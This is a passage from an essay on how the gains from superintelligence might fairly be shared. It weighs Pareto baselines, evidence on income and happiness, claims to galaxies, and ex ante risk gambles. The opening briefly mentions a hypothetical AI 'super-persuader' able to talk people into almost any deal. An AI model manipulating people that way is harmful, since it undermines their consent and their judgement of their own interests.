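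Asking people may not be enough either. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser of their own. Without some such protection, everyone's acceptance of an offer would be weak evidence that it left them better off.

### People who would not otherwise exist

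Each of these comparisons requires the same person to exist in both situations, which won't be true of most people in the far future. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Superintelligence would change where people work, whom they meet and when they start families, so before long almost every newborn would be someone who would not have existed without it.

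Suppose Maya is born in 2070, in a world with superintelligence, and has 20 units. Without superintelligence, a different woman called Clara would have been born instead and would have had 25. Superintelligence hasn't made Maya worse off, because she wouldn't have existed without it. It hasn't made Clara worse off either, because she never exists. The world with superintelligence still seems worse, even though neither woman is worse off. Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

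A Pareto test with a baseline of no superintelligence therefore covers hardly anyone except people alive at the transition. Half of the people now alive were born in roughly the last thirty years. If births continue at a similar rate and death rates don't fall, the test will leave out about half the population thirty years after superintelligence arrives. The test would pass a future in which today's eight billion people take all the galaxies and everyone born later serves them, in lives barely worth living, because each of the eight billion gains and none of the servants would have existed otherwise. The test also leaves out digital minds that people create after the transition.

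Some philosophers reply that existing can itself be a benefit. But then any life worth living is an improvement on never being born, and the servants count as beneficiaries. Another approach compares positions instead of individuals. We could ask whether the poorest tenth of people in 2100 are better off than the poorest tenth would have been without superintelligence, whoever they are. This comparison captures the difference between Maya's 20 and Clara's 25. It works less well when the populations are very different, since 10⁵⁸ digital minds have no counterparts in a world of ten billion humans.

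A floor or a guaranteed share avoids the problem, because neither needs a baseline. Either test works the same way for Maya and her grandmother, if the rule covers both.

Whether future people are counted can reverse the answer on when to launch superintelligence. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, and his results usually favour short delays. In 2003 he had counted everyone who might ever live, and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The results differ because the people who die during a delay already exist, while nearly everyone who would benefit from a safer launch does not exist yet. Häggström dislikes the narrower approach because it leaves out these future people. He cares about future generations, as many people do, and Bostrom's calculation of what existing people want omits that concern.

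### What forecasts could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about whether the woman with 20 units is better off than she would have been without superintelligence because they expect different rates of economic growth. If she would have had 15 units instead of 25, the outcome passes. Better evidence could also narrow disagreements about how fast safety research lowers the risk, whether ordinary medicine will slow ageing, and what an uncontrolled race would lead to. In the case of two great powers, it could show which would probably win a conflict, and therefore what each could gain by refusing a deal.

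No forecast could show that the woman was entitled to 40, so people who agree on every number in her table can still disagree about whether she has a complaint. Forecasts also can't settle whether a threat should improve anyone's bargaining position, whether the first to reach a galaxy may keep it, whether the old man can demand that other people take a risk for his sake, or whether it matters that Maya has less than Clara would have had.

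The race baseline raises the factual question of whether governments could stop a race if they tried, and the moral question of whether a company may take credit for being better than a race it helped to start. The company has an obvious interest in treating the race as inevitable.

Even the factual questions may never be settled. Once superintelligence exists, nobody will observe the world without it, so the 25 units will always be an estimate, and the woman and the company will have reasons to estimate it differently. What she had beforehand is on record, which is a practical argument for Drexler's baseline, even though it is one of the easier baselines to beat.

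## How much are additional resources worth to people?

Even if everybody agrees that the woman went from 10 units to 20, they can still disagree about how much better her life is. The extra ten units might have improved it greatly, or she might already have had nearly all she wanted.

The dispute over shares depends heavily on how much additional resources are worth to people. If humanity gets only 1% of the reachable resources, people whose wants can be satisfied with limited resources lose almost nothing, but people for whom value rises in proportion to resources lose 99% of the value they could have had.

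### Income and happiness

In a 2021 study by the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth, the average happiness of employed Americans kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond $200,000 a year. He had prompted 33,391 adults on their smartphones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment. An earlier study, published in 2010 by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton, had led many people to believe that money stops making Americans happier at about $75,000 a year. It used over 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey.

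Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the smartphone data, comparing happier and unhappier people within each income group. Among the least happy 15%, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then almost stopped rising. In the middle of the distribution it rose steadily, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The older survey had asked yes-or-no questions to which most people gave the happy answer, so it could identify unhappy people but couldn't measure how happy everyone else was.

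Income has a small effect on happiness. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That is roughly four doublings of income, so each doubling goes with a little over one point. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

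Even the flattening among unhappy people may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, a flattening curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line. He also found that the data were sparse above $200,000.

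Killingsworth's later *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 people from his American sample with two wealthy groups of 2,129 and 49 people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, people with low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 on a 7-point scale, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle-income and low-income people.

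The comparison is rough, so this evidence against satiation is not as strong as it looks. The group of 49 comes from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, and Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues note that each was worth more than $125 million. Nobody asked the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment. All of these studies also compare different people at different incomes, so some of the difference may arise because cheerful people earn more, or because the rich differ in other ways. Killingsworth himself doubts that money alone would make most people so much more satisfied.

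### What lottery winners tell us

Lotteries hand out money at random, which removes most of this problem. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared people who had the same chance of each prize but won different amounts. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets.

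Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect showed no sign of fading over the years, which suggests that people didn't just get used to being richer. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large, and the researchers couldn't distinguish either from zero.

The difference between life satisfaction and happiness matters when judging whether abundance makes people better off. Lindqvist and colleagues converted lottery prizes into yearly income and compared their estimated effects with the ordinary correlation between income and well-being. The lottery effect was about equal to the correlation for life satisfaction, but only about a third as large for happiness. More money seems to improve how people judge their lives much more than how they feel.

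The prizes were also small compared with what superintelligence might bring. The typical player's household could expect about $1.37 million over the rest of the player's life, so a $400,000 prize raised its lifetime resources by 29%. Raising them a thousandfold would take a prize of about $1.4 billion, and only eight survey respondents had won more than $1 million.

### Beyond the range of the data

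In Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023), Killingsworth describes his data as pretty good up to incomes of about $500,000 a year. A thousandfold increase on an income of $50,000 would be $50 million a year, a hundred times that. Drexler's assumption of logarithmic utility fits the averages over the range researchers have studied, which is about five doublings, but owning all the reachable stars would take humanity through about 115 doublings.

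The scales reach their maximum long before that. At a little over one point per doubling, 115 doublings would add about 140 points to a 100-point scale. The pattern therefore has to break at some point, and when it does, a survey can't show whether people have stopped gaining or have only reached the top of the scale. Someone who answers 7 out of 7 today and lives for ten thousand healthy years may still only be able to answer 7.

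Today's rich can also buy only what exists. A billionaire can't pay to stop ageing or to think ten times faster. If superintelligence makes such things possible, additional money could become much more valuable at the point where it starts to buy them, even if it made almost no difference before that point.

These surveys also compare people who were richer or poorer than others at the time. A household on $250,000 has more than most of its neighbours, and part of its advantage may come from that. If everyone's income rose together, that part would disappear.

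### Richer than whom?

In "Neighbors as Negatives" (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer found that people with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more. The World Database of Happiness lists his sample as 8,944 adults in the United States, who rated their happiness from 1 to 7 in interviews between 1987 and 1994.

Later work complicates this. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) links higher incomes in a person's postal district to greater happiness, and higher incomes elsewhere in the same metropolitan area to less. Rich people nearby may pay for better schools and parks, while rich people across the city mostly raise the cost of living or make others feel poor. Of these effects, only feeling poor by comparison is a concern for status.

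*Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) supports a bigger role for status. It is a much larger study, with survey data from over 90,000 people in 109 countries. Within one country, high earners have both more money and a higher rank, so it is hard to tell which matters. Comparing countries helps separate the two, because the same income can put someone near the top in a poor country and near the bottom in a rich one. Moving from the bottom of a country's income distribution to the top was associated with rating one's life nearly one point higher on a ten-point scale. Once the researchers accounted for rank, absolute income had no statistically significant effect.

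Growth may still improve people's lives. People in the richest quarter of countries rated their lives about two points higher than people in the poorest quarter. The researchers adjusted for health spending, unemployment and similar differences between countries, but growth pays for some of these things. Without those adjustments, absolute income did matter. The effect of rank also disappeared when they adjusted income for household size, and the analysis left out the top and bottom 5% of incomes. Still, the study suggests that a good part of what individuals gain from a higher income comes from overtaking others.

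The effect of rank seems to depend on the society. It was over three times larger in the most materialistic countries and about 80% smaller in those with the most civic engagement. So a society that shares the gains of superintelligence might also be able to make people care less about who has more.

In a question reprinted in Harvard Magazine, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. According to the personal-finance post *Would You Rather… Make $50k or $100k?*, 52% chose the $50,000 income. Other reported results for the same choice are as low as 33%.

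Survey respondents give up nothing when they choose between hypothetical incomes, and some may not believe that prices would stay the same if everyone else earned $200,000. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on the survey's design and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income. The answers also vary with the type of good. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a Swedish survey in which people cared a great deal about having a higher income or a better car than others, but not about having more leisure or a safer car.

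### When a gain becomes a loss

A strong preference for relative position could turn a gain in resources into a loss of well-being. Suppose people care about their own resources and about how these compare with the average, both measured in doublings, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on the comparison and 1 − *w* on their own resources. A person is then worse off if *w* is greater than the number of times their own resources double divided by the number of times the average doubles.

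In the move from (10, 10, 10) to (150, 11, 11), the two people with 11 gain 0.14 doublings while the average rises by 2.5. They are worse off if they give relative position a weight above about 5%. In Drexler's thousandfold expansion with a 90–10 split, the poorer side gains 7.6 doublings while the average rises by 10, so it is worse off only if the weight exceeds 77%. The claim that everyone gains is therefore fairly safe when everyone's resources grow a lot, but even a slight concern for relative position can overturn it when most people's resources grow only a little.

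If people cared only about rank, growth couldn't make everyone better off, and the size of the gaps between people wouldn't matter. Being last by a factor of two would feel the same as being last by a factor of a thousand, so a minimum share would help only if it changed the order or produced ties.

The Pareto test has the advantage of taking each person's own ranking of outcomes as given. It seems wrong to let someone block another person's good fortune out of envy, but if we exclude such preferences, we are deciding which preferences count, and the test loses that advantage.

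### Buying years instead of luxuries

People seem to care less about rank in safety and leisure, and perhaps least of all in staying alive. In July 2026, a critic of AI 2040's epilogue used the value of staying alive to argue against permanent inequality in space. The critic wrote that a larger mansion soon stops adding much to anyone's life, but more galaxies will let a person live longer. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much *negentropy* as one, meaning order that can still do useful work, and every living body and every computer uses it up. On this argument, a person with one galaxy would live roughly a thousandth as long as a person with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when advanced AI arrived.

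The critic concedes that even one galaxy would support an extremely long life. Humanity now uses about 2,500 watts per person. If someone could store all the energy a star like the Sun gives off in ten billion years, it would supply one person at that rate for about 10³³ years. The energy from a galaxy of 100 billion such stars would last that person about 10⁴⁴ years, compared with the universe's current age of about 10¹⁰ years.

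The thousandfold difference therefore matters only if a person survives long enough to use up the smaller share. If ageing were cured and people kept the 0.07% yearly death rate in Bostrom's calculation, they would live for 1,400 years on average, whether they had one galaxy or a thousand. Even if the yearly risk of death were one in a billion, accidents would kill almost everyone before they had used a noticeable part of a single star.

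Resources can also make people safer. A digital mind could keep copies of itself in different places. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being lost before anyone could replace it, the chance of losing all of ten copies would be 10⁻²⁰. Keeping ten copies would take far less than a thousand galaxies. The remaining dangers are those that could destroy every copy at once, such as a war or a hostile government, and more matter may do little to protect against them.

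The argument works much better for people who use energy quickly. Running a million times faster wouldn't be enough, since a galaxy would still last about 10³⁸ years. But a digital mind that grew until it used all its galaxy's starlight as the stars emitted it would have nothing to spare, and with a thousand galaxies it could grow a thousand times larger. If it measures its life in experience instead of calendar years, that could give it about a thousand times as much life. The critic speaks of "subjective existence", so this is probably the intended case. The thousandfold difference in lifespan would then apply mainly to people who choose to become something very different from a human being.

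Extending a life from 80 years to 10⁴⁴ is worth 93% as much as extending it to 10⁴⁷ if each doubling of a lifespan adds the same value, but only 0.1% as much if every year is worth the same. People can test their own view by imagining a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 1% chance of a thousand galaxies, with immediate death otherwise. Someone who values every year equally should take the gamble, since it offers ten times as many years on average, but I expect hardly anyone would.

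This is a problem for the critic's case for equal shares. If each additional year is worth the same however long someone lives, moving galaxies from the rich to the poor doesn't raise total well-being, because one side loses as many years as the other gains. The case then has to rest on fairness alone. If additional years are worth less and less, redistribution does raise the total, but the person with one galaxy already has almost everything a long life can offer.

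The critic also points out that people in rich countries still die of poverty, for example because they can't afford medicine, and expects a milder version of this to continue. This seems a good reason to doubt a guaranteed minimum paid in money, since richer people could bid up the price of what everyone needs to survive. The objection is weaker against a guaranteed share of the energy itself.

### Aims that never run out

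Many people want things for the world as well as for themselves, and some of these aims have no natural limit. For example, if one happy life is good, two might be twice as good, and so on up to as many lives as the universe's resources can support.

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) examines how much of the future's possible value we are likely to get. He compares outcomes with the best feasible future, which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future has at least half of that value, and a "near-best" future at least 90%. He suspects that a society like ours, but without its worst flaws and with plenty of everything people now want, might fall far short of even a mostly-great future.

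The essays treat bounded and unbounded views of value separately. On a view that is linear in resources, the value of the future depends on the fraction of all resources that people put to the best use. If they use 10% of the galaxies that way and the rest for things that are nearly worthless on that view, the future is about 10% as good as it could have been, even though that 10% contains more happiness than all of history.

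Small changes in that fraction can therefore matter a great deal. MacAskill gives an example where humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the entire 20% risk of not surviving. Someone who holds a linear view and accepts these numbers won't regard giving up a few per cent of the galaxies as minor.

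### Trading galaxies

People with different aims can often do better by trading. Suppose that half of humanity's resources belong to preservers, who want the Milky Way left wild, and half to builders, who want as many happy minds as possible anywhere. If each group holds half of every galaxy, the builders get half of what they want, and the preservers can keep only half of the Milky Way wild. If they trade, the preservers can have the whole Milky Way and the builders all the other galaxies. The preservers then get everything they want, and the builders get all but about one part in 20 billion of what they want.

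The trade would work even if the builders started with only 1% of the resources, as long as the preservers had no use for distant galaxies. The result depends more on whether the preservers' wants can be fully satisfied than on how much the builders own at the start. A rule against selling shares would prevent the trade.

Suppose the preservers were replaced with artists who want as much matter as possible turned into sculpture. Both groups would value every galaxy equally, so neither could offer the other galaxies it cares less about. Each would get half of what it wants, and if there were ten such groups with equal holdings, each would get a tenth. The future would then fall far short of mostly great by any one group's standards, even though they all bargained in good faith.

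They might still find a use of resources that serves several aims. If happy minds could live inside the sculptures, and both builders and artists considered this 80% as good as their first choice, each group would go from 50% to 80%. It is hard to guess how often such combinations exist. Producing happiness as efficiently as possible may leave little room for anything else, for the same reason that Bostrom's hedonium left no room for human brains.

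Trade also requires somebody who wants the right thing and owns something to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that only some people aim at what is good, and that they reach a great future by compromising with the rest. They see no reason to expect people with correct moral views to win a fight, so the prospects look poor without compromise. A company or government that controls everything has no need to trade. The builders may also not trust the preservers' promise if nobody can enforce agreements across millions of light years.

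Threats are a further problem, because someone who knows that the builders hate suffering could threaten to create it unless the builders meet their demands. MacAskill tentatively gives bads such as suffering 4 to 10 times the weight of comparable goods. At a weight of 10, a future would have no net value if one eleventh of its resources went to suffering and the rest to equally intense happiness. At a weight of 4, the share going to suffering would have to be one fifth. He expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, but threats could undo most of what trade had achieved without being carried out often.

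Moral aims also make it harder to say who is better off. Someone who wants every galaxy developed may receive one of her own and still consider the whole future a failure because her neighbours leave theirs empty. If her moral disappointment counts as a loss to her, she can object to almost any division. If it doesn't, an outcome can pass the Pareto test even though many people sincerely believe it is a disaster.

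### What evidence would help

Studying larger windfalls would give the most direct evidence about private wants. Researchers could follow people who randomly receive ten or a hundred times their expected lifetime income, and see whether each doubling still improves their lives by about as much as the last. Few lotteries pay that much, so researchers would need to pool winners from many countries. It would also help to measure the improvement on a scale with no fixed top, for example by asking people how much of their remaining life they would give up to keep the money.

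To separate the effect of wealth on how people feel from the effect of rank, researchers would need to compare places where everyone became much richer at about the same time with similar places where only a few people did. If superintelligence makes economies grow as fast as some forecasters expect, researchers may be able to make this comparison within a few years. It would show whether a person whose income rises tenfold feels any better when all her neighbours' incomes rise tenfold too.

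The lifespan argument depends partly on engineering questions, such as how much energy a digital mind needs and how safe it can become. It also depends on whether people who have lived for several centuries want the next century as much as they wanted the first, which nobody can observe yet.

Surveys could estimate how many people have aims that grow with the available resources, and what they would accept in exchange. Current answers may be unreliable, because hardly anyone has had a reason to think about what they would do with a galaxy. Even a perfect survey would only show what people value. Whether a second galaxy full of happy minds is as good as the first is a question for moral philosophy, and someone who thinks the second is as good won't change their mind just because most others are satisfied with one.

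## Does the criterion protect each individual?

Someone who values a second galaxy of happy minds as much as the first might be willing to sacrifice a few people to fill it. Suppose a medical experiment would kill one healthy person, who had fifty years left, and let a million others each live a year longer. On the total-value view, the experiment is worth doing because a million years outweigh fifty. It fails the strict Pareto test because it leaves one person worse off, and it would fail no matter how many people it helped.

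Many philosophers share the intuition behind this. *So severe and close restraint*, an article on cost-benefit analysis, describes their complaint that adding up benefits allows us to sacrifice some people for the greater benefit of others. They think a policy must be justifiable to every person it affects. T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory, contractualism, on this requirement. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates it with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist compares Ann's complaint with each other person's separately, and so saves her no matter how many people would get headaches.

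The Pareto test is cruder. It gives no reason to save Ann rather than cure the headaches, since both improve on doing nothing. And if treating Ann gave a stranger a headache, the treatment would fail the test.

### The price of "almost"

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler avoids that kind of absurdity by asking only that almost no one be worse off. But even 0.1% of eight billion people is eight million, and the criterion doesn't limit how much they can lose. A plan that killed all eight million could count as an approximate Pareto improvement if everyone else gained.

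Raising the required percentage still leaves many people unprotected. If 99.9999% of people must come out no worse off, a plan can still ruin 8,000 lives.

It also matters whether the same people keep losing. Suppose governments apply the test to one decision after another, and each decision harms a random 0.1% of humanity. After about 700 decisions, a typical person has an even chance of having lost at least once, but she has probably gained so often that she is still far ahead. If the same eight million people lose every time, perhaps because they belong to a minority with no political allies, they keep getting poorer.

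Abundance makes it easier to compensate the eight million. If total resources grow a thousandfold, 0.1% of the new total would give each of them a thousand times what the average person had before. That could make up for a lost job or farm, and the plan would then pass the strict test. So there is little excuse for using "almost" to cover such losses. The exception is needed for losses that money can't repair, including death, the loss people most need protection from.

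### Gambles that everyone might accept

Nobody knows in advance how superintelligence will turn out, so we also have to decide when to apply the test. We can apply it *ex ante*, comparing people's prospects before a risk is resolved, or *ex post*, comparing what actually happens to them. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) discusses the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any alternative does.

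Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of giving everyone the 1,400 years of life in Bostrom's simple model. Someone with 40 years left can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years if the launch goes ahead. If everyone wants to maximize their life expectancy, the launch is a Pareto improvement ex ante, even though it has a 20% chance of killing all eight billion people.

People who don't simply count years may refuse the gamble. If a person's present prospects are worth 10 to her and immediate death is worth 0, she will accept a 20% risk of death only if success is worth more than 12.5. She might doubt that even a thousand healthy years would be that much better than the life she expects. Scharding (2020) argues that people's attitudes to risk differ so much that some could reasonably reject any of the usual thresholds, and proposes using the population's average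 attitude instead. An average gives regulators a number, but it would still expose the most cautious people to more risk than they accept.

In a different gamble, superintelligence is certain to kill one person in five and give the rest 1,400 years. As long as nobody knows who will die, each person's prospects are the same as in the shared gamble.

| | One person's risk, as far as anyone knows | Who dies | Everyone's prospects improve? | Chance that nobody dies |
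|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gamble | 20% | Everyone or no one | Yes | 80% |
| Lottery | 20% | 1.6 billion unknown people | Yes | 0% |
| Known victims | 100% for some, 0% for others | 1.6 billion known people | No | 0% |

An average of 1.6 billion people die in every row. The lottery passes the ex ante test, although its result is certain to fail the ex post test. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 20%, the lottery would kill eight million people and pass even the approximate ex post test.

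Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the ex ante principle for cases like the lottery. In their example, two boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each on a scale where perfect sight is 1. The second would give one boy perfect sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to get perfect sight, so the second medicine is worth 0.825 to each on average, and the ex ante principle favours it.

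But suppose Teresa knew that the risky medicine would cure Adam and leave Bill at 0.65. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should choose the equal medicine, because it matters more to help the boy who would be worse off. If she knew that the risky medicine would cure Bill instead, she should make the same choice for Adam's sake. So she already knows that she would choose the equal medicine if she had full information, and it seems irrational to choose differently just because she doesn't know which boy would be worse off.

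The argument persuades only people who would already choose the equal medicine. Someone who adds up utility prefers 1.65 to 1.6 and would give the risky medicine even if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also allow that an equal chance might make an unequal result fairer. Teresa would then have to weigh that fairness against Bill's poor sight.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a medical panel, faced a similar choice in 2009. It judged that routine mammograms would, on average, do slightly more harm than good to each woman in her forties. It recommended against them, although they would have prevented some early deaths.

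If we would refuse to sacrifice 1.6 billion known people, we have the same reason to refuse the lottery, but not the shared gamble. With full information about the gamble, we would launch in the four cases out of five where everyone gains and refuse in the other, so we can't know beforehand which choice we would endorse. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument doesn't apply when everyone's outcomes rise and fall together. The objection therefore applies to a lottery that would sacrifice 1.6 billion people but not to a gamble that might end humanity. Someone who opposes that gamble needs other reasons, such as the loss of all future generations or the fact that many people never agreed to it.

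Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that agreement among adults does not settle the matter, because respect for autonomy covers only choices that a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. Their argument applies less well to a launch, because the people at risk are staking their own lives, though about a quarter of them are children under 15.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives a further reason for caution about the ex ante principle. It shows that anyone who accepts the principle, and who also ranks social options by their expected value, has to add up people's utilities with fixed weights, which leaves no room for giving extra weight to people who are badly off. So a principle that seems to respect each person separately can lead back to the adding-up that the Pareto test was meant to prevent.

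### When nobody knows who will lose

The philosopher Johann Frick thinks contractualists should judge risky policies ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will probably die. Rüger assigns a value of 10 to perfect health, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, and Frick would choose it because we can tell every parent that it was the best choice for their child.

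He would not choose a third vaccine that is certain to fail for a thousand children whose names we know. Each of those children could object to certain death, whereas with the risky vaccine each child could object only to a 0.1% risk of death.

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on whether we know who would die. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weaker than the rest. We must let him fire either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages disfigured for life, with lives rated 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, then on Frick's view we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, a shot at the weak box gives each hostage a 1 in 26 chance of death, for an expected value of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for the alternative. On Frick's view, we should then let the villain kill whoever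 is in the weak box, even though covering the glass hasn't changed what happens to anybody.

The difference between 9.62 and 9.52 also depends on how we describe the hostages. Zeta has a 1 in 26 chance of dying, but the same hostage, described as the person in the weak box, is certain to die. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the usual definition of the ex ante Pareto principle is incomplete, and that one way of completing it turns it into a version of utilitarianism.

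If a plan is acceptable only while nobody knows who will lose, a company proposing it has a reason not to find out. Frick accepts such ignorance when finding out would be very expensive, but a superintelligent system might identify the likely losers at almost no cost, which would remove that excuse.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes judging complaints by objective risk instead of by what people happen to know. Zeta is already in the weak box, so her complaint would keep its full strength even if nobody could see her. But the way developers train an AI system may also settle, before its launch, whether it would kill everyone. The 20% would then describe our ignorance, and people's complaints would be either very strong or groundless, though nobody could tell which.

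Another objection to the ex ante view, made in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it can't explain why we owe compensation to the victims of useful but risky activities. If people could claim only good prospects, the unlucky would already have received what they were due. A floor or a guaranteed share avoids this problem if it pays out however the risk turns out, though neither can help people who have died.

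### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In the gambles discussed so far, everyone agrees about the odds and wants the same outcome. People can also accept a gamble because they disagree about the odds and want different outcomes.

Suppose Ines wants humanity to spread across the galaxies, and Omar wants everyone to stay on a quiet Earth. Ines is 80% sure that superintelligence will lead to expansion, while Omar is 80% sure that it will lead to the quiet Earth. Each values their preferred future at 10, the other future at 0 and life without superintelligence at 6. Both therefore expect a value of 8 from launching superintelligence, and both vote for it. But whichever future follows, one of them gets 10 and the other gets 0. The launch is a Pareto improvement ex ante, because both expect to gain, yet it is certain to make one of them worse off and to reduce their total from 12 to 10.

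The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. Others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave their way of life intact. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge. No one in his example is irrational, but their reasons conflict, so someone who has only those reasons to go on can't tell whether the bridge is a good idea.

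*Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of victory. In Drexler's model of two great powers, each would need a 97.5% chance of winning before it gave up cooperation. If both were that confident, both would prefer to fight, and at least one would be disastrously wrong.

Mongin considers counting people's agreement only when they share both the beliefs and the values behind it. This would exclude Ines and Omar's vote, but he finds that even shared beliefs can mislead. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Someone who drew white will say it's probably odd, because the other person probably drew black. If both say so, the observer can work out that both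 drew white, so the number is even.

Safety teams could make the same mistake. Two teams might each know that a different one of a system's two safeguards has failed, assume that the other still works, and approve a launch that their combined knowledge would rule out. In the urn example, both people correct themselves as soon as they hear each other's answers. People should therefore share what they know before anyone treats their agreement as a reason to act.

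### Preferences about other people's lives

The Pareto test can threaten individual freedom even when everyone knows exactly what will happen. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) starts from the idea that some matters are nobody else's business. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would like your walls white. He proved that no rule for ranking social outcomes can guarantee even a very weak form of this liberty, respect every unanimous preference and work for every possible set of individual preferences.

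His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would rather make Prude read it.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

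Under liberty, each man decides whether he reads the book or nobody does. Prude decides not to read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd decides to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude" above "Lewd". As an article at Econlib explains, the ranking is then circular, and every option ranks below another.

If each man does as he likes with the book, Lewd reads it. Giving it to Prude instead would be a Pareto improvement, even though Prude hates such books and Lewd enjoys them. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a summary of Sen's complaint that the Pareto principle endorses an illiberal result.

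The strict Pareto test also lets people who take offence block other people's freedom. Suppose the ruler of a distant galaxy lifts a ban on music, and one man on Earth, who will never hear that music, would rather nobody played music anywhere. If going against his preference makes him worse off, lifting the ban fails the test, however many people it pleases. Among eight billion people, somebody will object to almost any new freedom, so the test would tend to preserve whatever bans existed at the baseline.

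We could reply that the man isn't really worse off. Mongin points out that what people prefer can differ from what is good for them, as when a smoker prefers to carry on smoking. In a passage reproduced in *Pareto principle*, the philosopher John Broome calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it is an attempt to get from individual preferences to the general good. If we judge by well-being instead, the music harms the man only if thinking about it distresses him. Even then, paying him for his distress would encourage other people to take offence.

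A simpler proposal is to count only each person's preferences about their own life. In Sen's example, Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it, so both get what they want if only Lewd reads it, and the paradox disappears. The man on Earth's objection to music would no longer count.

The rule also ignores people's good motives, which is a serious drawback. If a woman gives half of her galaxies to charity, the rule counts her as worse off, so her voluntary gift fails the strict Pareto test. We could ignore losses that people choose, but other problems would remain. Somebody who can't bear cruelty to animals would count as unaffected by a galaxy of factory farms. An objection to slavery in another galaxy would count for no more than an objection to music, so the slaves' protection would depend entirely on whether the test counted their own interests.

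### Living in someone else's galaxy

Neither the Pareto test nor a guaranteed share necessarily protects people who live on resources that someone else controls. Even if the galaxies are divided equally, one recipient could rule his share as a dictator, and subjects born after the division may have no baseline for the Pareto test and no share of their own.

The universal rights in the AI Futures Project's scenario are meant to protect such people. When the scenario came out, readers argued online about whether bans on slavery and torture would be enough. One critic feared that an agreement between the United States and China could give a dictator permanent power over as many as 10⁵² future people. The critic found this alarming even if most of those lives were good, but conceded that the harm done by such a ruler might be far smaller than the good done by well-meaning owners elsewhere.

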